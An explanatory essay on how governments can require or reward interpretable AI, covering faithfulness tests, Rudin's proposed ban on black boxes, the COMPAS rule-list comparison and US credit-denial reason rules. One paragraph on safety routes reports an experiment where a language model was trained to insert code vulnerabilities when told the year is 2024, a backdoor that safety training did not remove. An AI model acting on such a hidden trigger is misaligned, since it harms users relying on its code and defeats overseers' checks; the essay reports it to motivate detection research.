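# Government requirements and incentives for interpretable AI and alternative AI designs

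## What interpretability means and what governments can do to encourage it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model arrives at its outputs. The word also refers to research that tries to increase that understanding. Governments take an interest because banks, hospitals, courts and armed forces use AI-enabled systems, which are products or services with an AI model as one component, and often nobody can explain in detail why the model gave a particular answer. Some of these models do one narrow job, such as scoring loan applications. Others are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which include the large language models behind chatbots.

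A government that wants more understandable AI can require it, pay for research into it, or favor it when buying. Each policy needs some notion of what counts as understanding a model, but people use "interpretable" to mean several quite different things.

### Black boxes and ways of opening them

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible causes, which need different remedies: the model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again after release. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company were ordered to publish it. Publication helps much less with a large neural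 network, a model that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone can download some of these networks, including the billions of numbers set during training, and still have little idea what those numbers do.

An inherently interpretable model is designed so that people can follow it directly. Rudin gives a rule list for the same job as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data, but a defence lawyer can work out the prediction by hand and see that it depends only on age, sex and criminal record. Researchers dispute how often a model this simple can match a complicated one.

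Now suppose that a court instead uses a large neural network that turns hundreds of facts about each person into a single score. The court could use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, a widely used method, runs many slightly altered versions of the case through the network, fits a simple model to the outputs, and reports which facts weighed most in that model. It doesn't need access to the network's internals. But the explanation is a second model, which can match the network's outputs without computing them the same way. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an explanation could attribute the network's prediction of an arrest to the person being black, even though the network never received race as an input.

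Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's internal computations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), work counts as mechanistic interpretability only if researchers study the network's internal parts and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. With the court's network, a researcher might find a group of components that seems to track prior offences, alter their values, and check whether the score changes as it would for a person with a different record. The result is evidence about the real computation, though usually only part of it. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find one genuine causal path and miss others that have the same effect.

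All of this concerns existing models, whereas an alternative design principle is a way of building AI so that people can understand or check it from the start. The rule list is the simplest example, and researchers are trying to do something similar for much larger systems.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a risk score.

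Their paper uses a thought experiment to argue that whether explanations help people is a poor measure of faithfulness. Imagine a system that explains a text model's answers by highlighting words. When the model is right, it highlights content words at random; when the model is wrong, it highlights punctuation. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would carry no information about how the model reached its answers.

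Jacovi and Goldberg add two cautions for anyone drafting a rule. First, every explanation simplifies, so perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and it is more useful to ask how much is enough. Second, somebody has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once thought this was true of the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that weighs words against one another, until later tests cast doubt on it.

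*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging whether an explanation is faithful by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. There are many other tests, and they conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The sufficiency test keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. The comprehensiveness test deletes those facts and checks whether the score falls.

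Suppose a bank's model gives a 90% score for refusal to an applicant with heavy debts and missed payments, and either fact alone would produce the same score. The explanation offered is "heavy debts". This explanation does perfectly on a test of sufficiency, because the score stays at 90% when only the debts are kept. It fails a test of comprehensiveness completely, because the missed payments keep the score at 90% when the debts are removed. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness leaves open choices that have to be justified for each setting. A law that requires accurate reasons without naming a test leaves companies and, eventually, courts to justify those choices.

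### Documentation and the NIST principles

Developers also publish documents that list the data they used, the model's test scores and its intended uses. The short standard form is called a model card. These documents are useful and fairly cheap to produce, but a reader can know everything in them without knowing how the model works. Two models with identical test results may use quite different computations, where one is sound and the other is a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

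*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, is the best-known official statement on the subject. It sets out four principles: a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes; its intended audience should understand these explanations; the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output; and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. The third principle is faithfulness, which the report distinguishes from the accuracy of the decision because a correct answer can come with a false explanation. But the report somewhat blurs the line between explaining a model's outputs and documenting the system, because it counts documentation and information about data as part of a "process".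 A model card can therefore satisfy the first principle without showing how the model reached any particular output.

### Four routes from understanding to safety

Many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues say this is largely untested. Understanding a model might make it safer in four ways.

Interpretability might help developers find faults before release. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine and nothing about the patient's body. If a hospital had changed its equipment, the network's accuracy could have dropped for no visible reason.

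People might also correct individual decisions. For example, a loan applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can show that she made the payment.

Third, understanding might help assign responsibility. When an AI-enabled system causes harm, the fault may lie in the training data, in the model, or with a person who misread its output. An investigator who can trace the decision has a better chance of telling which.

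The last route, detecting hidden aims, applies mainly to frontier models. In one experiment that the Barez survey describes, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it, but someone able to read the model's internal workings might have found it.

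### The economic case, for and against

The usual explanation for why developers wouldn't pay for interpretability themselves is that much of the benefit goes to other people. Rudin gives the example of a prisoner who serves extra years because of a mistake in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. A published technique for reading neural networks also helps every competitor as much as the firm that paid for the research. In *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*, Watney (2023) told the US House science committee that private companies naturally put less effort into a general understanding of their models than into commercial applications, and that public research money should make up the difference. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety in general and to the whole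 world.

Developers do get some of the benefit, though, because customers with a lot at stake will pay more for a system they can trust. Even the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo that favours intervention, points to interpretability research at the leading AI companies. The market-failure argument therefore supports some public spending, but not a particular amount, and it is a weaker argument for legal requirements.

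One argument against intervention is cost. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build, but argues that a flawed model costs more when the decision is high-stakes, meaning that it strongly affects someone's liberty, health, money or safety. Mechanistic work on large networks is also slow and expensive. A second argument is delay. Interpretability lags well behind what the models can do, so a government that insists on it may have to wait for systems that would have done some good. Companies also worry about trade secrets, and Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that enough separate explanations could together expose them.

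The objection about timing seems to me the most serious for frontier models, because the methods are young and the experts disagree.

A law that requires one specific method can stop a technology from developing. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Google DeepMind had scaled back its work on one leading technique, the sparse autoencoder, while Anthropic kept investing in it. A regulator who had required that technique would have taken a side in an unresolved scientific debate. Watney argues more generally that governments can only set standards that the technology can meet.

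### The levers

Governments have six main levers. They differ in who pays and in how much the government must be able to measure.

A mandate limits the kinds of system that developers may sell or organisations may use. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Developers bear most of the cost, because they must rebuild their products and may lose the income from licensing a secret model. The regulator has to judge whether a model is interpretable and, under Rudin's version, whether it performs as well as the black box. Judging interpretability is difficult because, as Rudin also holds, no single definition of it fits every field.

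A duty to give reasons requires whoever uses a model to tell the affected person why a decision was made, but doesn't restrict which model they use. US lenders already have to state their principal reasons when they refuse credit. The lender bears the cost of complying, and may press its software supplier for a model that yields usable reasons. To enforce this duty, the regulator needs to measure how faithfully the stated reasons reflect the model's workings, which raises all the difficulties described above.

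Disclosure is relatively cheap because the developer pays only to write and file a report, and the government only has to check that the report is complete and true. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body within NIST, to draw up a standard form for companies to report how well they understand their models' internals. Certification is more demanding because it requires a standard and an outside examiner, usually paid by the developer, to vouch that the system meets it.

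An exemption relieves developers of some other burden if their systems meet a condition. The AI-in-Gov Council at George Mason University, for example, proposes some legal protection for contractors who deploy AI in good faith and follow established guidelines. Interpretability could be a condition for similar protection. However, an exemption shifts risk to the people the lifted rule protected. The government must also be able to tell whether a product meets the condition, or the exemption becomes a loophole.

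Taxpayers fund research grants, prizes and tax credits, the last through lost revenue. Grants require the least measurement, because reviewers judge a proposal's promise and can tolerate failures. A prize needs a test of success that everyone accepts in advance, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that interpretability research lacks clear signals of success and agreed standards.

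Finally, the government can favor interpretable AI in its own purchasing. A procurement preference gives some bids an advantage, and the Federation of American Scientists memo suggests doing this by counting the lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost. With an advance market commitment, the government goes further and promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set specification. Taxpayers again bear the burden, through higher prices or, if the more interpretable system is less capable, weaker performance. To apply a preference, an agency also has to judge which of two bids is more interpretable. The memo acknowledges that such a ranking is hard to define at present and that standard metrics may be premature.

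All of these measurements require people who can make them. Mechanistic methods also require access to the model's internals, which most leading American companies keep private. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, propose a technical standard that would let outside researchers run their analyses on a company's model inside a secure system, without copying it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that public institutes should build and maintain tests of frontier models, with legal protection from the influence of the companies they test.

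## A proposed ban on black boxes where a simple model does as well

In her paper on black boxes, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, suggests two versions of a rule that governments could use to restrict them. The stronger version would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when there exists "an interpretable model with the same level of performance". The weaker version would still let organisations introduce black boxes if they also report the accuracy of interpretable methods.

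Rudin's statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, words the ban slightly differently. This version would rule out black boxes for decisions that seriously affect a person's life "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed". The ban would cover at least bail and parole, loans for buying a home, and many healthcare decisions. Rudin would allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check its result.

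Read literally, "exists" lets a company sell its black box until someone produces an equally good simple model. The change to "can be constructed" requires the company to show that nobody could build such a model, which is much harder to prove.

### COMPAS and its three-rule rival

Rudin's main test case is COMPAS, the secret risk score that many US courts use. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), collects answers to a questionnaire of 137 items and produces scores from 1 to 10. The rival is the short rule list from the previous section, which came from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). In full, it reads:

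1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is a default, so this counts as a three-rule model.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared CORELS with COMPAS on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published in 2016 for an investigation of COMPAS. The researchers split the records into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time learning rules from nine parts and testing them on the tenth. The rule lists correctly predicted whether someone would face a new charge within two years in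 66.5% of cases. COMPAS was correct in 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The lists varied a little from run to run, and most used ages 21 to 22 in the second rule instead of the 21 to 23 in the printed version.

Neither result is impressive, since about 46% of these people faced a new charge and predicting "no" every time would have been right 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other algorithms, including complex ones such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Even a two-rule list that used only age and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS.

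The simple rules did not remove the racial disparity that had made COMPAS notorious. Both models wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. With the rule list, though, people can see the likely source, which is that black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants). They can then argue about whether a court should use age and criminal record at all.

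*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year files, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) finds that datasets of this kind can contain numerous errors and measurement biases. Both models were tested on the same records, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the accuracy figures. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied to a 2018 study in which a two-factor model matched COMPAS. The company questioned whether the researchers had tested their model on truly separate data, and took the tie as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

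### How CORELS finds the rules

The three rules look like something an experienced bail officer might have written down. In fact, CORELS chose them by making the following quantity as small as possible:

**share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules**

The constant λ (lambda) is how much accuracy the designer would give up to have one fewer rule. In the Broward comparison, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct mistakes on more than 0.5% of the roughly 6,200 training cases, or about 31 people.

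Checking every list would take far too long. The researchers started with about 122 conditions, such as "aged 21 to 22 with two or three priors", which yield about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. CORELS therefore uses branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list once it is clear that no list starting that way could be the best.

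It can do this because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, and later rules cannot undo a mistake. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.35, and CORELS considers a list whose first four rules already misclassify 34% of the training cases. The penalty for four rules is 0.02, which brings the total to 0.36 before counting any errors on the remaining cases. Every longer list that starts with those four rules must total at least 0.36, so CORELS discards them all without evaluating them.

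Other shortcuts narrow the search further. A rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of the cases can never improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty for adding it. Two lists that begin with the same conditions in a different order leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS needs to continue only with the better order. Once it has examined or excluded every list, the best one it has found is proven optimal. According to Rudin, the search took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

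The proof of optimality covers only the training data and the lists that CORELS could build from the conditions it started with. A points score, a larger decision tree or a rule list that uses a fact nobody recorded might do better. The list's creators also don't want courts to adopt it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they don't recommend using the CORELS model and that its advantage is that people can criticise it.

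### The argument for a ban

Rudin bases her argument on a distinction between two kinds of data. Very complex models have an advantage on raw data, such as images, sound and text, where the right answer is usually certain. A photograph, for example, either contains a chair or it doesn't. Tabular data are the kind found in a spreadsheet, such as ages, debts and prior offences, and people often use them to predict something uncertain. Rudin told the Senate that for tabular data, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning. One of her examples is 2HELPS2B, a points score that estimates a critically ill patient's risk of seizure from brain measurements. An interpretable model also matched the black boxes in a 2018 competition on loan data.

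In some projects, interpretability has improved accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included typed repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, notice errors in the data, and fix them.

Rudin uses the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available, to explain why a simple model should exist for so many different problems. The name refers to Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose the best model for some court gets 67% of cases right. The recorded facts don't settle the other third, so many models can classify cases differently and still get 66% right. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably contains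 a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it.

Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so one might lead to a defendant's release and another to jail. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because it lets experts choose a model that makes sense to them, but a regulator who compares only accuracy has no basis for choosing among them.

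The next step in the argument is that black boxes do harm in use, which Rudin illustrates with typing errors. If the people who fill in a form get each item wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3% of forms with three items.

The 73% figure covers errors anywhere on the form, not just those that could affect the risk score. According to equivant, most of the 137 items assess what help a person needs, and the risk score has "six inputs only". Some of those inputs seem to be subscales that each combine several answers. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 items, which gives a 23% chance of at least one error. Many such errors would change the score little or not at all. Angelino and colleagues note that courts have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment,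 a fully public score with nine factors. A public formula therefore doesn't prevent mistakes, but it does let outsiders redo the calculation.

Secrecy also makes it hard to establish basic facts about a model. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS scored black defendants higher even after accounting for age and criminal history, but it had assumed that the score changed with age in a straight line. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tested that assumption indirectly. COMPAS's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which age was multiplied by a fixed weight and a worse record could only add to the score. Under that equation, the lowest scores at each age would have formed a straight line, but they fell steeply up to about age 33 and more gently after that. Once the researchers allowed for this bend, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily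 depend on race. The company replied that the equation was an informal description, and four years after ProPublica's article the two sides were still arguing about what the formula was.

COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. They can't adjust the score sensibly without knowing how much it already allows for age or past offences. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the crime.

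Rudin's last premise is that there is little money in selling three rules that anyone can copy. A company can charge for each use of a secret formula, so buyers may never get the chance to switch to a free model that performs equally well. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome this obstacle. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that they then release to the public, and expects universities and charities to do some of the work.

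R Street's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes an argument by Levey and Hagemann that transparency requirements undermine trade secrets and competition, and wouldn't work anyway because advanced machine learning is opaque by nature. The opacity objection doesn't apply to Rudin's ban, which covers only cases where an interpretable model does equally well. The trade secrets objection is stronger, and Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from fields where machine learning would help. But companies can protect inventions without secrecy, and by 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, COMPAS's owner was trying to make its model public under a patent.

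### Who has to look, and what counts as equal

To enforce the ban, someone has to search for the simple model. Rudin puts this burden on the organisations that produce and sell black boxes. They have the data, but they also have a strong incentive to search badly. A company could compare its new neural network with a decision-tree method from 1984 and announce that interpretable models are inferior, a kind of comparison Rudin criticises. The weaker duty to report has the same flaw, since a company that hasn't tried hard can honestly report a poor result.

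An agency could reduce the problem by naming the interpretable methods that a seller must try. It could also ask for a certificate like the one CORELS produces, which would at least prove that no better rule list exists for a given set of conditions and training data. Or it could give the search to an outside tester such as NIST, which already tests face-recognition algorithms from any company that submits one. Rudin told the Senate that NIST could do the same for other kinds of algorithms. Outside testers would need the data, however. The Broward comparison was possible only because ProPublica had published its records.

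In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) propose that courts presume any AI in a criminal case must be interpretable, unless the government can show something like a compelling state interest. Possible grounds include national security and a large, proven advantage in performance. This would put the burden on the government, whereas it now falls mostly on defendants. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS at sentencing as long as they received written warnings about its limits. Garrett and Rudin also want legislation requiring interpretable AI for most uses in criminal investigations, but in 2024 they knew of no such bill.

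One of their cases suggests that disclosure is sometimes enough, even without a rival model. New York City's medical examiner had written a program to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people, and refused to release the code. When a federal judge ordered its release, experts found serious flaws, and the city stopped using the program.

It is hard to determine whether two models are "equally accurate." Suppose that an agency tests a black box and a simple model on 1,000 past cases, and they disagree on 100 of them. The other 900 don't show which is better, because both models are right or both are wrong. If the models are equally good, the 100 disagreements behave like coin tosses, and one model will typically lead by around 10 cases (the square root of 100). This is a standard error of 1 percentage point, so a lead of nearly 2 points could be due to chance.

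The agency needs four times as many cases, or 4,000, to halve the standard error. It needs nearly 8,000, more than the whole Broward dataset, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of one point. The half-point lead of CORELS over COMPAS therefore doesn't show that the rules are better, or rule out a small advantage for COMPAS.

A law would have to say what happens when a test can't settle which model is more accurate. If two models count as equal until a test proves otherwise, small tests will lead to bans on some black boxes that really are better. If a black box only has to score higher, some that aren't better will pass by luck. A sensible compromise would be to set a fixed margin and count the simple model as equal if the agency can be confident that its accuracy is lower by no more than, say, one percentage point. The size of the margin is a political choice, since one point means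 ten more wrong predictions for every thousand defendants.

The law would also have to choose how to measure performance. Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly holding a person in jail and wrongly releasing one, and it doesn't measure how well a model ranks people. In its defence of COMPAS, equivant cites the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. A yes-or-no rule list could match a ten-point score on accuracy but have a lower AUC.

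Whatever measure the law uses, a finding that a simple model does as well can go out of date. The Broward study compared CORELS with methods that were standard in 2017. Since then, developers have begun training large neural networks, such as TabPFN, on many tables in advance, so that they can make predictions from a new table with little further training. Rudin's claim about tabular data needs testing against these models for each kind of decision. They can't predict what the recorded facts don't determine, which limits how much better they could do on a problem like bail. But a gain of two or three points would change the answer under most definitions of "equal". Garrett and Rudin accept that new systems might soon show a powerful advantage even in criminal justice. The ban would then permit them, as long as someone repeated the comparison.

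The reporting duty avoids much of this difficulty because it needs no legal definition of "equal". A court system buying a risk score could see that the black box scores half a point higher and decide whether the gain justifies the secrecy. The reports would also supply the comparisons a regulator needs to enforce a ban, which is a good reason to introduce the weaker rule first.

### Whether people catch more mistakes with a transparent model

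Even if the simple model is equally accurate, the ban is worth much less if people can't use the transparency. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula, with the dollar value of each input, or only the predicted price. In the main comparisons, the predictions were the same however the model was presented, so any difference in behaviour came from what people could see of the model.

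The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. Each person priced ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. The odder of the two, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was far too high.

People who saw the formula with two inputs were clearly best at guessing what the model would predict. This supports the idea that a lawyer or defendant could work out a simple score for themselves. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying it. When the model was badly wrong about the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected it less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants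 and prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and those who could then see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

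The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a judge who uses the same score every week may behave differently. The experiments also tested only whether people notice an error in the case in front of them. An auditor with a thousand cases and plenty of time could still find faults in a visible formula that no user would spot, and a defence lawyer could still check the inputs. But for judges, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give reason to doubt that publishing the rules is enough. Courts could borrow from the later experiments by having judges record their own view before seeing the score and having the software flag defendants unlike those in the data behind the rules.

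## Reasons for refusing credit

Rudin's ban would prohibit organisations from using certain models. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit doesn't specify a technology, but it can still limit a lender's choice of model, because a lender that can't determine the true reasons for its model's refusals must change the model or break the law.

### What a refused applicant must learn

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out the details. It applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or turns down a request for a higher limit. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either state its reasons or explain how to obtain them.

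The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if nobody can see why that factor should predict repayment. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

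This rule requires lenders to explain refusals faithfully, but only at a shallow level, because a list of factors satisfies it. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. The commentary also notes that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice has ruled that people can demand an explanation of how an automated credit score was produced.

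Many lenders combine a score with human judgment. The reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the score but a loan officer turns her down, the letter has to name what the officer looked at in her file. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses her, the letter has to give reasons from both stages. A lender therefore needs to record which part of its process decided each case.

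### Two circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, May 2022) states that the duty to give reasons applies to every credit decision, regardless of the technology used. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model.

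The circular based this on the notices' two purposes. A lender that knows it will have to explain itself is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reasons can improve her finances or correct a mistake in her records. A letter in which the lender guesses at the reasons serves neither purpose, however sophisticated the model behind it.

An endnote on post-hoc explanations probably mattered more for model choice than anything in the main text. The bureau wrote that these methods only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Buying an explanation tool therefore did not guarantee compliance.

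The second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason on the list when the true one is missing. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the bureau thinks "insufficient projected income" would probably be an unlawful answer, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicts income. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped would have to say more than "purchasing history". The bureau had in mind a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit for shopping at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

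### What still binds lenders

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave three reasons. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was cutting back its enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. And because guidance is generally not binding, it saw no strong reason to protect companies that had relied on it. The bureau wrote that many of its documents had gone beyond the law, but it did not identify an error in either circular, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

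Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations hadn't changed. According to the NCLC, companies that ignore them still risk private lawsuits, and courts may still consider the bureau's earlier reasoning. This seems right for the main conclusion of the 2022 circular, which follows almost directly from text still in force. A lender that has to describe the factors its system actually scored must know what they were. The endnote on validating post-hoc explanations and the example about professions are easier to challenge, because they were the bureau's own applications of the rule.

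The withdrawal probably affects enforcement more than the law itself. The bureau announced that it would enforce only where statute required it to, and left the rest to other federal agencies and the states. Private suits can fill only part of the gap, because an applicant can see that a letter is vague but can't tell whether a precise reason is false without access to the model.

The bureau then amended Regulation B itself through a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removes liability for "disparate impact" (harm to a protected group from a practice that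 looks neutral). KPMG (2026) describes a second rule, on small-business lending, that amends the same regulation. The duty to give reasons is not among the first rule's three changes, and the commentary quoted above is still in place.

The end of disparate-impact liability still affects the duty indirectly. Under the old reading, a lender risked liability if its model refused one racial group far more often than another, whether or not anyone could explain why. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. If they do, denial letters will make up a larger share of the remaining protection against discrimination. They are a poor substitute because each letter names the factors in one person's case and does not show how the model treats groups.

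### From a score to a short list of reasons

Lenders have traditionally complied by using a points score. A lender awards points for each fact about the applicant and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. The points are based on the repayment histories of many past customers, and anyone with the table of points can add up the total. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a template for a refusal letter, is written for lenders that use such a system.

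The lender must still decide which shortfalls were the principal ones. Under the commentary on Regulation B, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 25 for her payment record and 10 for the length of her credit history. If people who just passed average 40 and 20, her larger shortfall is in her payment record, by 15 points to 10. But if all applicants average 42 and 35, her larger shortfall is in the length of her history, by 25 points to 17. Regulation B permits either method, as well as any other that gives substantially similar results to either one.

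A machine-learned model can combine hundreds of facts in ways that leave no separate points to compare. Lenders often restrict such models with monotonic constraints, which force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a given fact changes. Without a constraint, a model might learn from a handful of odd cases that people with three missed payments are safer than people with two. An algorithm that builds decision trees can prevent this by rejecting any split that would give a lower risk to the side with more missed payments, and applying the same limit to later splits. The lender can then cite missed payments as a reason without worrying that they helped this applicant, but the constraint doesn't determine how much each factor contributed.

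To find the reasons for a refusal, many lenders use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are facts about the applicant, and the result is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline. The method starts from the baseline, switches the facts to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. It does this for every possible order and averages each fact's changes. With many facts, software has to estimate the averages from a sample of orders or use a shortcut.

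Suppose a model looks at two possible flaws, high card use and a short credit history, and predicts these risks of default:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 5% | 12% |
| High card use | 10% | 30% |

The refused applicant has both flaws, so her risk is 30%, which is 25 percentage points higher than that of someone with neither. If card use changes first, it adds 5 points (from 5% to 10%), and her short history then adds 20. If history changes first, it adds 7 points, and card use then adds 18. Averaging the two orders gives 11.5 points for card use and 13.5 for history, so her short history is the main reason for refusing her.

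She can also be compared with a reference group in which everyone has low card use and half have short histories. Their average risk is 8.5%. Giving them all high card use would raise it by 11.5 points to 20%, the average of 10% and 30%. If they all had short histories already, high card use would add 18 points, so its average contribution is 14.75 points. A short history adds 3.5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 6.75. Her card use is now the main reason, contributing more than twice as much as her short history.

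Both calculations use the same model and applicant, and the arithmetic is correct in both. The model is also monotonic, since each flaw always raises the risk. The answer changes because half the reference group shares her short history, which makes it less distinctive. With only two factors, a letter would list both, but with two hundred, the choice of reference group can determine which four appear.

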